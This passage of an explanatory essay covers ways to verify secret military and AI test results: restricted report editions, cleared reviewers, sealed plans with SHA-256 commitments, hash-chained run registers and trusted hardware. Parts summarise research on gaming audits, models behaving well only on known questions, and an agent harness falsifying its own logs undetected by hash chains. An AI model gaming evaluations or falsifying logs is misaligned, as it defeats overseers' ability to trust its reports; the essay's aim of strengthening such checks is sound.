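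Some official reports disclose almost nothing. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) has a public page with a title, a number, a date and a note that no redacted version is available. Readers can request the report by name but can't judge its contents. In September 2026, GAO published the same three facts about a classified report on munitions, according to Defense Daily, but the title revealed a main finding by mentioning "persistent shortages". GAO later released a public version without the classified information, which Defense Daily's *Pentagon Needs Overarching Munitions Plan, GAO Says* describes. That version included GAO's recommendations, one of which was to put a single office in charge of a munitions plan.

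### One report in two editions

The Pentagon's operational test office has tried publishing a public summary alongside a fuller, restricted edition. In December 2021 its acting head, Raymond O'Toole, announced a restricted edition of the annual report to give Congress and Pentagon staff details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs raising transparency concerns* (2021). The public edition, released the next month, omitted performance data on more than 20 programmes, including the Ford-class aircraft carrier (Breaking Defense, 2022).

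Publishing both a public and a restricted edition can be a sensible compromise, because testers can be franker with the people who decide whether to buy a weapon. But officials may restrict whatever is embarrassing. POGO passed the restricted edition to Breaking Defense, which found little in the section on the F-35 fighter that would surprise people who followed the programme closely. This suggests the office restricted too much, but the evidence covers only one section, and reporters may not recognise which details an enemy would value.

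The law at the time required an unclassified version whenever the office sent Congress a classified report. But the restricted edition was "controlled unclassified information", so it was technically unclassified. In December 2022 Congress amended the U.S. Code to also require a version without such controls. The office returned to a single public report in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Nickolas Guertin, then the office's director, still defended the earlier practice as more open towards Congress.

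In July 2026 the office put even the public editions of its reports behind a login. Officials also briefly took the reports offline after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they still gave paper copies to news organisations, according to The Straits Times. That was a better compromise because reporters could still compare official claims with test results. The newspaper also reported that in 2026 defence officials blocked GAO's yearly F-35 report for the first time in more than 20 years by labelling it controlled unclassified information.

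### Letting someone else look

If the public can't see the evidence, somebody else may be able to check it for them. Each way of doing this requires readers to trust someone.

| Method | What it can show | What readers must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary with a restricted annex | The main result and its limits | Whoever decides what goes into the annex |
| Independent reviewer with a security clearance | Whether the public claim matches the secret report | The reviewer's independence, skill and access |
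| Witnessed run | That one run happened as described | The witness, and that the run was typical |
| Test data held by a third party | That the developer had not seen the questions | The holder, and that the questions are realistic |
| Repeat by a second laboratory | That the result doesn't depend on one team | That the laboratories don't share a faulty simulator |
| Unclassified stand-in problem | Performance on a problem anyone can inspect | That the stand-in resembles the real problem |

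"An independent reviewer confirmed the result" could mean that the reviewer saw a few slides in an afternoon or had full access for a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit for AI companies that distinguish such cases. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and mostly take the company's statements on trust. At the second, they spend months and repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picked results but not hidden systems. The third takes years and can uncover most concealment. Only the fourth, which uses several independent teams and unannounced inspections, is designed to catch determined deception. Only the lowest level was achievable when the proposal appeared in January 2026. The proposal gave late 2027 as a possible date for the highest, if companies and governments invested soon.

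Besides a clearance, reviewers need access to the secure rooms where people handle the most sensitive material. The 2025 reorganisation of the test office restricted its staff's access to these rooms, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office.

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.102 requires simulations to be validated even in "special access" programmes, which have stricter secrecy than ordinary classified ones. For programmes that the department's test office oversees, the office must receive the validation plan at least 30 days before the runs for record, and it analyses the results independently. However, the programme itself, rather than a neutral party, owns the database that stores the results.

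The test director can also send observers to operational tests and the preparations for them. The preparations matter because an observer who arrives just before take-off may not learn that someone parked the target launcher where the drone's camera works best.

When a third party holds the test data, the developer has to hand over a final version of the software before seeing any of the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who knows the data in advance can pass an audit with a model that performs badly on new examples. The third party therefore needs fresh data for each audit, which is expensive when the data are images of foreign missile launchers.

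Stand-in problems avoid most of these difficulties, and the Air Force used them in its DASH experiments. But *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) points out that people rarely care how a model performs on artificial data for its own sake. A reviewer with security clearance could run the same software on the secret problem and the stand-in, then announce only whether the two scores were within, say, 5 percentage points of each other.

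### Sealing a plan before the test

A cryptographic commitment lets an institution prove later that it has not changed a secret document. It uses a hash, like those that testers record for software. SHA-256 is a public formula that turns any file into a hash of 64 characters. For example, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes the hash throughout, and it then begins ef537f25.

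Suppose Aldermoor, the invented company from earlier, plans a secret night test of its Lantern software.

1. It writes the plan, including the software version, the number of runs and the pass mark, and saves it as a file.
2. A computer generates a long random number, which Aldermoor adds to the file and keeps secret.
3. Aldermoor calculates the SHA-256 digest of the whole file.
4. On 1 June it publishes the digest somewhere it can't edit later, such as a newspaper.
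5. It runs the test on 8 June.
6. A cleared inspector receives the plan and the random number in a secure room, recalculates the digest and compares it with the one in the newspaper.

The random number prevents guessing. Suppose an enemy knows the standard wording of Aldermoor's plans but not the distance to the launcher or the pass mark. With 200 plausible distances and 50 plausible pass marks, there are 10,000 possible plans. Without the random number, the enemy could use a laptop to calculate all their digests in about a second and find the one that matched. A random number of 256 bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for any computer to try.

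According to Luck and colleagues, a commitment must be hiding, so that the digest reveals nothing about the plan, and binding, so that nobody can later produce a different plan with the same digest. If Aldermoor lowered the pass mark from 95% to 90% after a poor result, the inspector would get a different digest. To cheat, Aldermoor would have to prepare two plans with the same digest, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts unless someone finds a flaw in SHA-256. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would need roughly ten trillion years.

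If the digests match, the inspector can announce that Aldermoor followed the plan it had on 1 June, without disclosing the plan. If the government declassifies the plan and the random number decades later, anyone can repeat the check.

Aldermoor should also seal its decisions about what to report. In their checklist, Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to commit in advance to the subgroups and comparisons they will publish. If Aldermoor commits to a separate score for fog in its sealed plan, it can't quietly leave that score out.

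A matching digest doesn't show that the plan was any good. Aldermoor could seal a plan for a simulator in which every decoy is easy to spot. Even a careful plan with perfect records can produce a bad measurement. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes two test campaigns that used language models as observers, with plans fixed in advance and digests of every file. The records had no defects, but both campaigns failed the reliability standard the researchers had set beforehand. The sealed plan was still useful because the researchers could not lower the standard after seeing the results.

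A matching digest also doesn't rule out other tests. Aldermoor could seal ten plans, run ten tests and show the inspector only one that Lantern passed.

### A numbered register of runs

The inspector can make it harder to hide tests by requiring a register of every run. Each run, including practice runs, gets the next number before it starts, and Aldermoor enters the outcome afterwards, even if the run crashed. Each entry contains the digest of the previous one, so altering entry 7 would change the digest in entry 8 and in every entry after it. Aldermoor publishes the latest number and digest every week, so it can't rewrite the whole register later without being noticed. If an announcement covers 400 runs and the register has reached 460, anyone can ask what happened in the other 60.

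| What a dishonest company might do | Sealed plan | Sealed plan and register | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the pass mark after the test | Reveals it | Reveals it | |
| Leave out a registered run that failed | Misses it | Reveals it | |
| Make runs on an unregistered computer | Misses it | Misses it | Records of computer use, informants |
| Enter a false result | Misses it | Misses it | A second log that someone else keeps |
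| Use an unrealistic simulator | Misses it | Misses it | Comparison with live tests |

Unregistered runs are the biggest gap. *MemStrata* (2026), a technical report with sealed records of its own tests, acknowledges that a dishonest reporter could still select favourable results from runs made outside the official test program. An inspector can look for such runs by comparing the register with records of computer use. If 400 registered runs of five minutes each should take about 33 hours and Aldermoor's simulator was busy for 330, the difference needs an explanation. It may be innocent, such as software development. A company could also hide runs from this check by renting another computer.

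False entries are a risk whenever the company being tested also writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents that write software. In 28 runs, the researchers made the program that runs one agent falsify its own log, omitting a reply in half the runs and inventing a sentence in the other half. The log's chain of digests passed inspection all 28 times, because it can reveal only changes made after an entry is written.

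Reading the log carefully didn't help much either. When the researchers made one alteration to each of several other logs, panels of human readers recognised only 37% of the altered ones. Keeping a second log outside the program that wrote the first did work. In one set of tests, comparing the two revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. For Lantern, a government computer could record every image the simulator sends to the software and every label the software returns. This works only if Aldermoor doesn't control that computer as well.

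### Could a machine do the inspecting?

Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read. The processor can sign a statement of which software ran there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the person checking sends a new challenge each time, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such hardware to test a small language model. In their design, the developer loads an encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted questions. Neither sees the other's secret, and the result goes into a public log. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that keeping the questions secret also prevents developers from training a model to behave well only on those questions.

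The prototype took about 110 times as long as an ordinary graphics chip to process 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and cost $5.80 rather than $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer secure graphics chips to cut the extra cost to about five times the normal price, which would be affordable for an important military test. But readers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a foreign government might not trust an American one. The hardware also can't verify that the questions are realistic.

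A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a manufacturer, because it proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular result and reveals nothing else about the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates the method as still needing research, because producing proofs for the largest models takes far too much computing. None of the four vendors the paper examined sells such a product. Researchers have demonstrated the method on small models, though, so it may become practical for a drone's image recogniser long before it does for a large language model.

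### Does checking take too long?

Sealing a plan takes minutes, and an inspector doesn't have to repeat a whole test. Suppose Aldermoor claims that Lantern was right in 93% of 400 runs, when the true figure was 88%. Aldermoor must then have falsified at least 20 results. If it has to hand over all 400 results before the inspector picks 60 runs at random to repeat, the chance that those 60 include at least one false result is about 96%.

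Couteau and colleagues worked out that to halve the error a check can detect, the company has to do about four times as much work, but the inspector only about twice as much. Their method also works when the two sides grade some answers differently, as long as the error it has to detect is more than twice their average disagreement. For instance, if two officers disagree about 5% of battle plans, the method can't check a success rate more precisely than to within 10 percentage points.

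Sealing also lets a force postpone the inspection. In an emergency, it could publish the digest, send the drone to the front and have the inspector check the records a month later, although troops would bear the risk in the meantime. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that independent assessments found no undue delay from the test office's work. But that finding concerns conventional weapons programmes, most of which take years. An audit that takes months can't finish within the Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial AI models. The Pentagon has to extend the deadline or accept a shallower check, and it should disclose its choice.

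### Do summaries help the enemy?

The Pentagon worries that enemies could use AI to build "vulnerability profiles" from published reports. The best response is to publish fewer kinds of detail. The number of runs and the reviewer's name add little to such a profile, however many reports an enemy collects. Officials could also test the danger by giving an AI model everything already public, with and without the new summary, and checking whether the summary helps it work out a protected detail.

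Publishing only a test's date and result is unsafe in two situations. If the programme itself is secret, even the date reveals too much. If a missile defence already in service fails a test and nobody can fix it quickly, reporting the failure could invite an attack. In both cases, only people with security clearances can check claims about the system, and the public has no good reason to believe favourable ones.

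### What if a state wants to mislead?

Governments can gain from exaggerating their weapons, to frighten rivals or to win money from their own legislatures. According to Terrill, Congress gave the test office responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986 after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle. Governments can also gain from concealment, because an enemy can't prepare for a capability or exploit a weakness it doesn't know about. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Responsible Statecraft that some service leaders prefer to field weapons without scrutiny because they hope for jobs with weapons manufacturers.

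Review by people with security clearance is a good defence against one part of a state misleading another. Lawmakers need accurate figures to decide what to buy, even if they are happy for rivals to believe inflated ones. But they might then keep quiet while the public hears the inflated figures. A reviewer could promise never to confirm a false claim, but if the reviewer is silent only about false claims, the silence reveals which claims are false. A government that wants to keep rivals uncertain will therefore ask the reviewer to stay silent about some true claims as well, so the public can't tell whether those claims are true either.

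None of these methods can stop a state from deceiving outsiders if it controls the developer, the laboratory, the reviewer and the hardware. Such a state could seal a genuine test plan and keep an orderly register while running the important tests elsewhere. Foreign inspectors with the powers granted at the highest audit level might discover this, but few armed forces would let a rival's inspectors examine their newest weapons.
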